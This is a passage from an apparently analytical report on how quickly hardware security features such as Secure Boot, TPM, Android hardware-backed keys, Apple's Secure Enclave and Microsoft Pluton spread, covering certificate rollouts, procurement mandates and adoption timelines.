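Cerberus and SPDM only partly overlap. Cerberus protects and measures firmware, which DMTF left to device makers, while SPDM standardises how a device reports the result. A device could therefore use a chip like Cerberus to take the measurements and SPDM to send them. The Open Compute Project itself turned to SPDM for communication between parts. The conference slides list its November 2020 guidance on attesting system components among the standard's adopters. That guidance came 11 months after SPDM version 1.0 and well before Linux or OpenBMC could run the checks.

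## UEFI Secure Boot: from specification to default-on

PC makers adopted Secure Boot faster than the TPM, SPDM or any of the processor designs above. Microsoft built on a specification published in April 2011, and 18 months later shops were selling Windows 8 computers with Secure Boot switched on. But Microsoft did not require new server models to ship with it on until January 2021, and in November 2026 the company was still sending replacement certificates to PCs already in use.

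### The chain of keys

Whoever can edit Secure Boot's lists of accepted and revoked software decides what the computer will start, so the firmware accepts a change only if it carries the right signature. Microsoft (2025) describes the hierarchy:

| Part | Who usually controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | PC maker | Approves changes to the key exchange keys |
| Key exchange key (KEK) | Microsoft and the PC maker, each with its own | Approves changes to the two lists |
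| Allowed list (DB) | Microsoft and the PC maker | Names signers and programs that may run |
| Revoked list (DBX) | Microsoft | Names signers and programs that may not |

Suppose Microsoft learns that criminals are using a flawed start-up program. It adds the program's hash to the revoked list, signs the change with its key exchange key and sends it out through Windows Update. The firmware checks the signature and stores the new entry, which malware on the PC cannot remove without the key. But Microsoft cannot replace its own key exchange key this way, because that change needs the PC maker's platform key.

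When someone turns on the PC, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot Overview*, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The firmware checks the stored lists against the platform key.
2. It checks the code that add-in parts such as graphics and network cards carry for use at start-up, known as option ROMs.
3. It checks Windows Boot Manager, the program that loads Windows. If the check fails, the firmware tries a backup copy, and if that fails too, it starts the PC maker's own recovery process.
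4. Boot Manager loads the core of Windows. If there is a problem with the core or its drivers, a recovery program starts instead.
5. Windows starts its antimalware software before most other drivers, so that the software can inspect them.

### Why 18 months was enough

Microsoft announced in September 2011, five months after the release of version 2.3.1 of the UEFI specification, that it would use its Windows 8 certification programme to make sure that new PCs shipped with Secure Boot on (Mangefeste, *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*). Windows 8 went on sale on 26 October 2012.

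PC makers could add Secure Boot without a new chip, because the firmware keeps the keys and lists in memory that the PC already has, and no TPM is required. By 2011 most new PCs also had firmware based on UEFI, even if it imitated the older BIOS when it started Windows. Firmware suppliers had to write and test new code, but PC makers could keep their existing circuit boards. Attendees at Microsoft's developer conference that September received a Samsung tablet that already had a Secure Boot switch in its settings menu.

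Microsoft could also set one rule for the whole market. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*, a PC with an Intel or AMD processor had to meet four conditions to be certified for Windows 8:

- Secure Boot was on by default.
- The firmware trusted Microsoft's certificates, and so any start-up program Microsoft had signed.
- The user could add other signatures to the allowed list.
- The user could turn Secure Boot off completely.

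The last two conditions addressed a complaint that Secure Boot would shut out other operating systems. By contrast, makers of Arm tablets, which ran Windows RT, had to prevent users from turning Secure Boot off.

The 18-month lead time depends on the starting point. Mangefeste wrote that version 2.3.1 improved an existing secure boot protocol, and the previous version, 2.3, dates from May 2009. Measured from that date, the lead time to PCs with the feature on by default was about three and a half years. Most computers released before Windows 8 did not support Secure Boot, so the public specification had achieved little until Microsoft decided to require it. The 18 months therefore show how fast manufacturers can act once a platform owner has decided to require a feature that needs only new firmware.

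### Linux and the shim

The new PCs trusted Microsoft's certificates but not those of Linux distributions, the versions of Linux that companies or volunteer groups package for users. A standard Linux installer would therefore not start unless the user turned Secure Boot off or added a key by hand.

Linux distributions solved this with a small program called shim. Microsoft signs shim with the certificate it uses for other companies' software, so the firmware accepts it. Shim contains the distribution's own certificate and uses it to check the next program, usually the boot loader GRUB, which then loads Linux. Only shim needs Microsoft's signature, so the distribution can update GRUB and Linux without asking Microsoft for a new one. Users can also register their own keys with shim, for example to run a driver they compiled themselves.

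Ubuntu added support for Secure Boot in October 2012, the month Windows 8 went on sale, and Fedora followed in January 2013. Debian, the volunteer project on which Ubuntu is based, did not add support until July 2019. Until then, anyone who installed Debian on a new PC had to turn the feature off.

### PCs already in use

Microsoft applied its rule only to new PCs. It told owners of older ones that they could move to Windows 8 or 8.1 without Secure Boot, because the hardware requirements had not changed since Windows Vista.

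Many PCs that could have used Secure Boot ran without it. UEFI firmware of that period often had a legacy mode, which imitated the old BIOS so that older operating systems would start, but Secure Boot does not work in that mode. Windows 7 did not support Secure Boot, so a company that bought Windows 8 PCs in 2013 and installed Windows 7 on them to match its other machines had to turn it off. If the company later upgraded those PCs to Windows 10, they normally stayed in legacy mode, without Secure Boot.

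To change such a PC, someone has to convert the disk to the layout that UEFI uses and change two firmware settings, and every add-in card must have signed code. Microsoft released a disk conversion tool in 2017, but the company could not do the rest remotely. Its certification rules had barred software from controlling the Secure Boot setting so that malware could not turn it off, which also prevents a Windows update from turning it on. A person therefore usually has to open the firmware menu on each PC. Some PC makers give companies management tools that can change the setting, but home users generally have to do it themselves.

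Windows 8.1 showed a message on the desktop when Secure Boot was not configured correctly, but Microsoft soon released a patch to remove the message. Even Windows 11 requires only that a PC be capable of Secure Boot, although some online games now run only if it is turned on.

According to Microsoft, most devices made since 2012 support Secure Boot and shipped with it enabled. At the five-year pace that Lansweeper's scans suggested for business PCs, half of PCs in use would have had Secure Boot by about 2018. The share with it switched on was lower, and how much lower depends on how many owners had used legacy mode.

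### Servers and cloud virtual machines

Windows Server 2012 supported Secure Boot, but Microsoft did not require server makers to turn it on. In 2020 Microsoft announced that server models introduced from January 2021 would have to ship with Secure Boot on to be certified for the next major version of Windows Server. The requirement came more than eight years after the one for PCs.

Server owners had less reason to want Secure Boot and more to lose from it. Many run Linux, often with drivers that they or a supplier built separately, including drivers for graphics processors. With Secure Boot on, most distributions refuse to load an unsigned driver, so the owner has to sign each driver and register the key on every server. A home user who gets a start-up error can turn Secure Boot off in a menu, but the same error on a thousand servers can stop a company's business.

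Cloud companies faced the same problem with their customers' software. Google introduced virtual machines that supported Secure Boot in 2018 and later made that type standard, but it left Secure Boot off unless the customer turned it on, so a customer can have the feature available for years without using it. Amazon added Secure Boot in 2022 for customers whose machine images include the necessary keys. Microsoft, which controls both Windows and its cloud, added its version in 2021 and has since been making it the default for new virtual machines.

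### Revoking flawed boot loaders

Secure Boot accepts any program signed with a trusted key, including old versions with known flaws. An attacker who gains control of a PC can replace the current boot loader with an older signed version and exploit its flaw. To stop this, Microsoft has to add the old versions to the revocation list on each PC.

BootHole showed how hard revocation is. In July 2020 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed a flaw in how GRUB reads its settings file. The file is not signed, so an attacker with administrator rights could edit it to run any code before Linux started. Nearly every Linux distribution used GRUB, and the revocation had to cover many years of signed versions. According to shim's developers, it added 150 hashes and three certificates, which took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that PCs typically set aside for the revoked list. Two more revocations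 of that size would nearly have filled the space. Red Hat's first update to fix the flaw also left some servers unable to start.

The developers then gave each component a generation number. Shim now refuses any version below a minimum, so a single number can block every earlier version. This saves space but doesn't remove the risk. In August 2024 Microsoft raised the minimum through a Windows update, which stopped Linux from starting on some PCs with both systems installed.

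BlackLotus, a bootkit that criminals used, runs before Windows and can therefore hide from antivirus software. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022, but Microsoft had not revoked the old boot managers, so BlackLotus brought a vulnerable copy with it. According to Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (2026), it can disable BitLocker and Microsoft's antivirus program, but the attacker usually needs administrator rights or physical access first.

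In May 2023 Microsoft released a wider fix but left the revocation off by default. There were too many vulnerable boot managers to list one by one, so Microsoft planned to revoke the 2011 certificate that had signed them all. System Center Dudes, a blog for Windows administrators, describes four steps, each of which depends on the one before, needs restarts and can fail on unprepared firmware. The PC has to accept a new certificate, install a boot manager signed with it, revoke the old certificate, and record the oldest boot manager version it will accept, in that order. If an administrator revoked the old certificate first, the PC would no longer start Windows. Revocation also stops old installation discs and recovery drives from working unless someone updates them.

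### Replacing the 2011 certificates

The certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 had expiry dates, and all of them fell in 2026:

| Certificate from 2011 | Expired | Used to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allowed and revoked lists |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' boot loaders and option ROMs |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot loader |

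Microsoft issued four replacement certificates in 2023, because it split the second certificate into one for boot loaders and another for option ROMs. A PC without them still starts, since its firmware still accepts programs signed with the old keys. But the PC can no longer receive new boot managers or revocations, so it has no protection against future bootkits like BlackLotus. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* reported after the last expiry that machines would continue to boot normally.

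Microsoft began sending the certificates through Windows Update in 2024, and many PCs made since then already contained them, according to its playbook for administrators. It grouped older PCs by model and firmware version, and a group received the certificates automatically only after enough similar machines had installed them successfully. Microsoft greatly enlarged the eligible groups in June 2026, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot update released to all, hours ahead of expiry* (2026). The update of 10 November 2026, three weeks after the last of the old certificates expired, was still adding more groups, according to @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026).

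Centrum.cz reported that Microsoft had not published how many PCs lacked the new certificates. In February 2026, four months before the deadline, an administrator commenting on an event page posted by Heather_Poulsen (2026) said that about half of his devices were up to date, but this was only one organisation. By late June, Windows Latest reported that the vast majority of supported PCs were eligible for automatic installation.

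Unsupported PCs are a separate problem. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) explains that Windows 10 machines get the certificates only if their owners have joined an extended updates programme. Clubic's *Windows ne mettra plus à jour certains PC à partir de* cites StatCounter's estimate that 26.92% of active Windows PCs in France still ran Windows 10 in June 2026. StatCounter did not count how many had joined the programme, so the share of French Windows PCs left out for this reason is known only to be below 27%.

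**What failed.** Most of the reported failures came from the firmware. In July 2026 engineers from Microsoft and 11 PC brands answered administrators' questions online, and Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) collected the cases they could not resolve:

- **Locked disks.** Some HP firmware updates corrupted the TPM's record of the Secure Boot settings, on which BitLocker relies, so PCs asked for a recovery key at every restart. An administrator with more than 7,000 HP laptops and workstations found that on one test model the new firmware triggered the problem every time, while the previous version did not.
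- **Missing key exchange keys.** About 700 HP laptops accepted the new certificates for the allowed list but not Microsoft's new key exchange key, which needs the PC maker's approval. HP's suggestions did not help.
- **Too little memory.** One user said that HP had removed some 2018 models from its list of supported devices because the firmware's memory could not hold the new certificates.
- **Faulty firmware menus.** A journalist who tested 10 to 15 PCs found that some ASUS boards applied the revoked list only with Secure Boot temporarily off, and almost every ASRock board needed a manual key reset. He finally replaced one motherboard.

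These cases came from people seeking help, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026) reported that Microsoft stopped sending the certificates to some groups of PCs while it waited for firmware fixes. Older models might never get those fixes, since makers may provide firmware updates only during a product's support period, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). Even after a successful update, the firmware will reject the new boot manager if a user restores factory settings that contain only the 2011 certificates.

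Servers depended more on their owners to make the change, and Microsoft advised organisations to plan and test it themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Windows Security app gets Secure Boot certificate status indicators* (2026), the new warnings about old certificates are off by default on Windows Server, while home PCs show them automatically. Linux servers do not use Windows Update, so they need a firmware update from the maker or a separate Linux tool.

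### Milestones and elapsed years

The intervals below start in April 2011, with version 2.3.1 of the UEFI specification. The date for reaching half of PCs in use is the estimate based on Lansweeper's scans.

| PCs | Date | Years from April 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft announces the Windows 8 rule | September 2011 | 0.4 |
| New PCs on sale with Secure Boot on | October 2012 | 1.5 |
| Half of PCs in use have the feature | about 2018 | about 7 |
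| Researchers disclose BootHole | July 2020 | 9.3 |
| Microsoft offers the BlackLotus revocation, off by default | May 2023 | 12.1 |
| Microsoft starts sending out new certificates | 2024 | about 13 |
| Last 2011 certificate expires, with replacement unfinished | October 2026 | 15.5 |

| Servers | Date | Years from April 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Server supports Secure Boot | September 2012 | 1.4 |
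| Google offers it on virtual machines, off by default | 2018 | about 7 |
| Microsoft requires it to be on in new server models | January 2021 | 9.8 |
| Amazon offers it on virtual machines | 2022 | about 11 |

If companies replaced servers as quickly as office PCs, the share of servers in use that shipped with Secure Boot on would have reached half in early 2026 at the earliest. The real date is probably later, because the 2021 rule covered only newly introduced models and makers continued to sell older ones.

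## Procurement rules and platform-owner requirements

Large buyers and platform owners, as well as legislators, can require hardware security features. A large buyer can refuse to buy computers without a feature, but its rule covers only its own purchases. A platform owner, the company whose operating system or product rules other makers must follow to sell compatible devices, can require the feature from every maker who wants its approval. The US Army and the Defense Department made the TPM a condition of purchase in 2006 and 2007. Microsoft and Google later set hardware requirements for Windows PCs and Android phones. In each case, products with the feature were already on sale, so the rule could increase the share of shipped devices that had it but could not shorten the time needed to design it.

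### The US Army's rule of 2006

In 2006 the Army's Network Enterprise Technology Command decided to require TPM 1.2 in all new Army computers. It planned to publish the rule that summer, but the Army's purchasing office had already applied the rule in March, when it bought Dell and Gateway laptops with the chip. The director of the purchasing project said in Nextgov's *Army to require built-in security* (2006) that the Army did not want to buy computers it would soon have to replace.

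The Army did not yet have software that made full use of the TPM. "We are pre-positioned with the hardware," an Army technology chief said in Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs*, adding that the Army would not install TPMs in older computers.

Requiring a security chip in new PCs before there is software that uses it can save time later. Suppose an organisation replaces a quarter of its PCs each year, and the software arrives in two years. If the organisation requires the chip now, half of its PCs will be able to run the software when it arrives. If it waits until then, reaching half will take another two years. The saving is much smaller if most of the PCs it would have bought anyway have the chip.

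### The Defense Department's memo of 2007

On 3 July 2007 John Grimes, the Defense Department's chief information officer, extended the requirement to the whole department in one paragraph of a memo that mainly dealt with encrypting data on laptops, handheld devices and removable storage. The memo, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices*, required all new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld devices bought for the department to have a TPM of version 1.2 or later "where such technology is available". Buyers who chose a computer without a TPM when one with a TPM was available had to justify the choice in writing to the official who approved such systems.

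The exception let the department apply the rule immediately, because buyers did not have to comply when no suitable product existed. It probably mattered most for servers and handheld devices, since makers had mainly put TPMs in business PCs. The Chip Security Act's limit to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment works in much the same way.

The Department of Defense explained its reasons in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008). It expected many future programs to use the TPM, and many parts of the department wanted to use the chip later to protect data on mobile devices. Owners of older computers did not have to add a TPM.

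The same document told staff not to use BitLocker for data covered by the memo, because BitLocker had not yet been validated under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic products. So in March 2008 the department required the chip in new computers but did not allow staff to protect that data with the best-known Windows program that used the chip.

The memo mostly followed the market. The department wrote that some of the armed services already required TPMs, and that the chip was readily available and standard on most new computers. Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive*, published in August 2007, described TPMs as built into virtually all computers shipped to companies and governments. Brian Berger of Wave Systems told Route Fifty that complying would be "like buying the next version of commercial desktops or laptops". Wave sold TPM software, so Berger had an interest in making the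 rule sound easy, but the department's account supports his.

The department did try to lead the market on encryption for handheld devices. Many BlackBerry and other models could not meet the federal standard when the memo came out, and the department hoped the policy would motivate their makers to comply. The memo's paragraph on handhelds had no equivalent of the TPM exception, although the department advised BlackBerry owners to turn on the encryption their devices already had.

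The TPM requirement has lasted. The National Security Agency's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) cites a department instruction that still requires a TPM in many devices where login details and stored data need protection. The agency has also advised buyers to write the requirement into their orders. A standing rule gives makers a reason to keep a feature in the products they sell to the government, even if other customers lose interest.

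### Microsoft's rule of 2016

Microsoft required TPM 2.0 in new Windows 10 devices from 28 July 2016 and enforced the rule through its hardware certification programme, as it had with Secure Boot for Windows 8. CIO's *Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* (2016) reported the date three and a half months in advance. The rule took effect almost exactly a year after Windows 10 went on sale, so Microsoft may have planned a one-year transition and told PC makers before the article appeared.

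Makers could comply quickly because TPM 2.0 was more than two years old and many could use a firmware TPM.

Microsoft announced that "all shipping devices" for Windows 10 must use TPM 2.0, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices*. The rule in Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* is narrower. It covers only new models and existing models that receive a major hardware change, such as a new processor, so a maker could keep selling an unchanged 2015 laptop without TPM 2.0. Microsoft also left the TPM optional on most editions of Windows Server and on Windows 10 IoT Core, an edition for small devices such as the Raspberry Pi.

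Sellers of motherboards for home-built PCs had more freedom than makers of finished PCs. When Microsoft announced Windows 11 five years later, Windows Latest's *Windows 11 minimum requirements* (2021) said that most people with custom-built PCs probably lacked a TPM. Tom's Hardware's *Shut Out of Windows 11*, however, said that many motherboards shipped with the TPM disabled, and that owners of processors from the previous three to five years had a good chance of enabling it in the firmware menu.

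Neither Microsoft's documents nor the press reports give the share of new PCs that shipped with TPM 2.0 before or after July 2016. TechRadar and CIO described the TPM as mainly a feature of business PCs until then, so the rule probably changed home PCs the most. By 2021 Windows Latest treated a TPM as standard on laptops bought after 2016. The share of new PCs with TPM 2.0 had probably come close to 100% by then, although makers may have taken a few years to retire older models.

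### Windows 11 and PCs already sold

In June 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0, even for upgrades of existing PCs. The 2016 rule had applied only to manufacturers. Microsoft could reach existing PCs because their owners would eventually want the new software or need its security updates.

Windows 11 came out less than four months after the announcement, but Microsoft supported Windows 10 until October 2025, which gave owners more than four years to act. Some needed only to change a firmware setting, and others could buy a TPM for an older motherboard. Practical 365 estimated that potentially more than a billion Windows 10 devices would need replacing over time. It expected little effect on companies, because the 2016 rule had already put TPM 2.0 in their newer PCs.

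Microsoft also limited Windows 11 to a list of approved processors, so a PC with a working TPM 2.0 could still be ineligible. Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (August 2021) added some of Intel's 7th-generation processors to the list but none of AMD's first Zen generation. Both generations were on sale in 2017, after the TPM rule took effect. A company could therefore have bought a PC with the required TPM that year and been unable to upgrade it to Windows 11 four years later. In Lansweeper's October 2021 scan, more than half of business workstations did not qualify for Windows 11, which suggests that Practical 365 underestimated the effect on companies.

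### Android's launch-version rules

Google publishes compatibility rules with each version of Android through the Android Open Source Project, which also releases the system's code. Anyone can use the code, but a device maker needs a licence to include Google's apps. According to the *Android 12 compatibility guide* from Esper, a company that sells software for managing Android devices, the maker must sign a distribution agreement and run Google's test suites.

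Several of the rules concern hardware-backed keys, which a phone stores and uses inside secure hardware, usually a TEE in the main processor. A banking app can use such a key to log in a customer, and malware that takes over Android still cannot copy the key. Key attestation lets the bank's server confirm that the key is in secure hardware. Verified boot, like Secure Boot, checks each piece of start-up software in turn, beginning with a key fixed in the hardware.

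Google often applies these rules based on the Android version a device launched with. A phone that launched with Android 6.0 and no hardware-backed key store does not have to meet the new requirement when it updates to 7.0, because a software update might not be able to add that hardware support.

| Feature | Earlier stage | Required in new devices |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-backed keys | Strongly recommended in Android 6.0 (2015) | Android 7.0 (2016), if the device has a secure lock screen |
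| Key attestation | Available in Android 7.0 | Android 8.0 (2017), if the device has Google Play |
| Verified boot | Required in Android 6.0 only above an encryption speed threshold | All devices in later versions |
| Separate security processor | Supported since Android 9 (2018) | Still only recommended in Android 17 |

In the Android 6.0 document, Google gave notice of the first rule in the table, saying it planned to turn the recommendation into a requirement in the next version. In *Keystore Key Attestation*, Google engineer Willden (2017) dates support for secure hardware to Android 4.1, released in 2012, and describes such hardware as already widespread before Android 7.0. He expected it to become universal "over the next few years", as people replaced older phones.

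Google moved too early in 2014, when it required every device with a lock screen to support full-disk encryption. The Register (2015) reported that Google had since exempted devices with little memory. Devices had to have encryption on by default only if they could run AES encryption at more than 50 megabytes a second. At that speed, a phone takes about 20 seconds to decrypt a gigabyte, so a slower phone might have been frustrating to use.

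Google later removed the speed threshold. The Android Open Source Project's rules for Android 17 require encryption on all newly launched devices, but a phone whose processor has no AES instructions may use the Adiantum algorithm instead. Adiantum probably made it easier to extend the requirement to cheap phones without waiting for their processors to improve.

Google has not required Android phones to have a secure element, a security processor separate from the main one, which gives stronger protection against physical attacks. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026) cites an estimate that 45% of Android devices had one in 2023, and reports that almost all modern phones have some kind of hardware-backed key storage. The lack of a mandate may explain part of the gap, but cost probably explains some of it too, because a secure element takes extra hardware, while a trusted execution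 environment (TEE) uses the processor that a phone needs anyway.

### What the rules could shorten

The table compares when each rule was announced and took effect with the available evidence on new devices.

| Rule | Announced | In force | New devices before | New devices after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, TPM 1.2 | July 2006 | March 2006, in purchasing | No count | All new Army computers, if buyers complied |
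| Defense Department, TPM 1.2 | July 2007 | Same day | Virtually all business PCs | Little room to rise |
| Microsoft, TPM 2.0 in new PCs | By April 2016 | July 2016 | TPMs mainly in business PCs | No count, probably near 100% of finished PCs |
| Microsoft, TPM 2.0 for Windows 11 | June 2021 | October 2021 | Already required in finished PCs | Probably little change |
| Google, hardware-backed keys | 2015 | 2016 | Widespread | Nearly all modern phones |

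How much time a rule saves depends on how many new devices would have had the feature without it. Suppose owners replace a fixed number of devices each year, a shipped share *s* of new devices has the feature, and replacing every device takes *L* years. After *t* years, up to *L*, the installed share is

*installed share* = *s* × *t* / *L*

If PCs are replaced after *L* years and a share *s* of new PCs have a feature, half of the PCs in use will have it after *L* / (2*s*) years, as long as *s* is at least 50%. Lansweeper's scans suggest that *L* is about ten years for business PCs. At that rate, a feature in 60% of new PCs takes 8.3 years to reach half of those in use, and a rule that raises the share to 100% cuts this to five years. If 90% of new PCs already have the feature, the same rule saves only about seven months. By this calculation, the Defense Department's memo could have saved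 very little time, while Microsoft's 2016 rule could have saved years for home PCs.

Getting below five years would require owners to replace their devices sooner. Microsoft's Windows 11 rule gave them a reason to, but there is little sign that they did at first. In Lansweeper's scans, the share of business PCs with TPM 2.0 switched on rose only slightly faster between October 2021 and September 2023 than it had on average since 2016. Some of that increase may have come from companies turning on chips they already had. Microsoft still supported Windows 10 during those two years, so owners could put off the expense.

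Design time also limits how quickly a rule can take effect. Microsoft and Google could enforce their rules soon after announcing them because chipmakers had already built the necessary hardware. If no chip contained the required feature, a maker would first have to design one that did, which can take several years. A rule could still help if it set a firm date far enough ahead for chipmakers to include the feature in their next generation. Google has said that support for secure elements will "likely become a requirement in a future release" of Android for devices with a suitable processor. But it has not named the release, so a phone maker cannot plan a chip around it.

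## One company or many: how control of the product affects speed

Microsoft and Google need launch rules because other companies build most of the PCs and phones that run their software. Apple designs the chips, firmware and operating system for its own devices and sells the finished product, so it can add a security feature without asking another company to adopt it. This control seems to shorten the time between the first product with a feature and the point when most new devices have it. Its effect on design time is hard to test because such companies usually keep designs secret until launch. Controlling the whole product doesn't make customers replace old devices sooner.

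### Apple's Secure Enclave and T2

The Secure Enclave is a small processor inside Apple's main chips that stores keys and checks fingerprints and faces. It has its own fixed start-up code and protected memory, so the phone's main software can request a fingerprint check but cannot read the stored print. It first appeared in the iPhone 5s in September 2013, and Apple lists it in every iPhone from that model on except the cheaper iPhone 5c, which went on sale at the same time with an older chip and stayed on sale until 2015.

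Apple has not published what share of iPhones in use had the Secure Enclave in those years, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose owners kept an iPhone for four years, and 60% of the iPhones sold in the first year had the feature, 90% in the second and all in the third. That share would then have been 15% after one year and 38% after two, and would have passed half in early 2016.

Macs took longer. They ran on Intel processors until 2020, so Apple could not put its own circuits in the main chip. It added a separate chip, the T1, to some MacBook Pros in 2016. The T2, which HEXUS dates to 2017, also checked the start-up software and encrypted the disk. By the end of 2018 the T2 was in the MacBook Pro, MacBook Air and Mac mini, so probably in most new Macs. If people replace Macs as slowly as companies replace office PCs, half of the Macs in use had a T2 or a newer Apple chip by about 2023.

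### Chromebooks, Titan and Nitro

Chromebooks, which are laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, had a TPM and verified boot from the first models, sold by Samsung and Acer in 2011. That was a year before Windows PCs shipped with Secure Boot on and five years before Microsoft required TPM 2.0. Google did not build these laptops, but makers needed its approval to sell a Chromebook, and suppliers already sold TPM chips. Because Chromebooks were a new product with no older models in use, the shipped share and the installed share were both 100% from the first day.

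Google and Amazon have even more control over their own data centres, because they buy the servers, write much of the software and are the only operators. Google's Titan chip checks a server's firmware before the server starts. Amazon's Nitro system moves networking, storage and virtual machine management from the main processor to cards that Amazon designs, and a Nitro security chip guards the server's firmware. Google announced Titan in 2017, and that November Amazon released C5, its first type of virtual machine built fully on Nitro. Amazon then used Nitro for nearly all its new types but kept renting out older ones. Neither company publishes the share of its servers that have these chips, so the time they took to reach half of the installed base is unknown.

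T2, Titan, Nitro and Microsoft's Cerberus were separate chips that worked beside another company's processor, so companies could add them, like an ordinary TPM, without waiting for the next processor generation. They may therefore have spread quickly partly because the feature was on a separate chip.

### Pluton in Microsoft's products and in other companies' PCs

Microsoft's Pluton security processor offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because similar technology went into a product that Microsoft sold itself and into PCs that other companies made. Microsoft and AMD built the technology into the Xbox One console, released in 2013. Microsoft set the console's specification and wrote its software, so every unit had the feature. Microsoft also used Pluton in Azure Sphere, its system for securing small connected devices such as sensors.

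In November 2020 Microsoft, together with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, announced Pluton for Windows PCs (Microsoft, 2020). Most PCs then kept their keys in a separate TPM chip, and a thief with physical access could tap the wires between that chip and the processor. Putting Pluton inside the processor removes those wires. Pluton could take over the TPM's job using the existing TPM commands, so BitLocker would work without changes.

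Microsoft's *CES 2022* (2022) presented one of the first Pluton PCs, a Lenovo ThinkPad with an AMD Ryzen 6000 processor. According to IT Pro's *What is the Microsoft Pluton security processor?*, the first models were due to ship in May 2022, 18 months after Microsoft announced Pluton. But Microsoft let PC makers ship Pluton turned off, and Lenovo did so on seven ThinkPad models, according to a Lenovo list quoted in Thurrott's *Lenovo Will Not Enable Microsoft’s Pluton Processor by Default*. Owners could turn it on in the firmware menu, but Microsoft advised switching off BitLocker first to avoid being locked out, and owners also had to set up fingerprint or face login again.

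Other companies left it out:

- **Intel** did not include Pluton in its 12th-generation Core processors, although it had helped develop it. It told CRN's *Microsoft Pluton Is Getting Hammered By Intel vPro* that it had long offered equivalent security, and it was promoting its own vPro business features.
- **Dell** said that Pluton "does not align with our hardware security approach" in its business PCs, and pointed out that the design depends on support inside the processor.
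- **Lenovo** could not offer Pluton on its Intel-based ThinkPads at launch, as Windows Central's *Why Dell and Lenovo aren't using Microsoft Pluton for security* reported.

HP, Acer and Asus did not comment to CRN. Microsoft replied that adoption of new hardware depends on each company's product plans, supply chain and customers, and takes time.

In 2024, Microsoft announced that Pluton would be on by default in all Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines with fast circuits for AI. Sakib (2025), in *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor*, describes what each chipmaker had to build. AMD had included Pluton since Ryzen 6000. Intel added a security engine to its Core Ultra 200V chips, which came out almost four years after Microsoft first announced Pluton. Qualcomm runs Pluton's functions as protected programs on its own security processor.

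By June 2026, almost every new Windows laptop qualified as a Copilot+ PC, according to Windows Latest (2026). This is a journalist's impression rather than a count, and it leaves out desktops, but most new Windows laptops probably have Pluton now, four years after the first one and five and a half years after the announcement. Even Dell now appears to include Pluton, since a Dell support page lists seven of its models on which Windows failed to display Pluton's details. If nearly all new PCs have Pluton from 2026 and owners replace a tenth of all PCs each year, half of the PCs in use will have it around 2030.

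Microsoft has since stopped using Pluton as the TPM, the use it put first in 2020, on new AMD and Qualcomm chips from 2026. PCs with those chips use the processor maker's firmware TPM or a separate chip instead. *Microsoft Pluton 2026 silicon no longer serves as TPM*, an October 2026 post on Windows 11 Forum, quotes the change in Microsoft's documentation. Older PCs keep their configuration, and new ones still use Pluton for other security functions. Microsoft gave no reason, according to IT之家's *微软重新分工 Win11 硬件安全*.

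### How many companies had to act

The table shows the number of companies that each had to decide to support the feature before a customer could have it. It leaves out factories that build to order and suppliers of parts already on sale. Dates marked "est." are the estimates given above.

| Product and feature | Companies | First product | In most new devices | In most devices in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
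| iPhone, Secure Enclave | 1 (Apple) | 2013 | within a year or so | 2016 (est.) |
| Mac, T2 | 1 (Apple) | 2017 | late 2018 | 2023 (est.) |
| Google servers, Titan | 1 (Google) | by 2017 | not published | not published |
| Amazon servers, Nitro | 1 (Amazon) | 2017 | not published | not published |
| Chromebook, TPM and verified boot | 2 (Google, laptop maker) | 2011 | at once | at once |
| Xbox One, Pluton | 2 (Microsoft, AMD) | 2013 | at once | at once |
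| Windows PC, Pluton | 3 (Microsoft, chipmaker, PC maker) | 2022 | by 2026, for laptops | 2030 (est.) |

Three companies can produce a Pluton PC, but reaching most of the market takes more. According to Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) of the market research firm IDC, Lenovo sold 24.9% of all PCs in 2025, HP 20.2%, Dell 14.4% and Apple 9.0%. Lenovo and HP together sold 49.6% of the PCs not made by Apple. Even if both put Pluton in every machine, they would need a third maker to pass half of that market. Intel, which makes most PC processors, also had to take part, as did Microsoft, so at least five companies had to agree.

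The more companies that have to include a feature, the less likely it is that all of them will. If each has an 80% chance of including it in its next product, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them include it is 51% for three companies and 33% for five. Real companies do not decide independently. When Intel left Pluton out, every maker that bought Intel chips had to leave it out as well. One company can also get others to adopt a feature by making it a condition of something they want. Microsoft did this with Secure Boot and Windows 8, and more than a decade later with Pluton and Copilot+. Google did it with Chromebooks from the start.

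A company can move quickly without owning the whole product, but it needs the power to set conditions. Microsoft had that power in 2020 and chose to leave Pluton optional.

Apple's control is narrower because it covers only Apple's own products. In 2025, Apple sold 25.6 million Macs, while other makers sold about 259 million PCs. A feature that only Apple adopted would be missing from about nine-tenths of new personal computers, even if every new Mac had it.

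### When the clock starts

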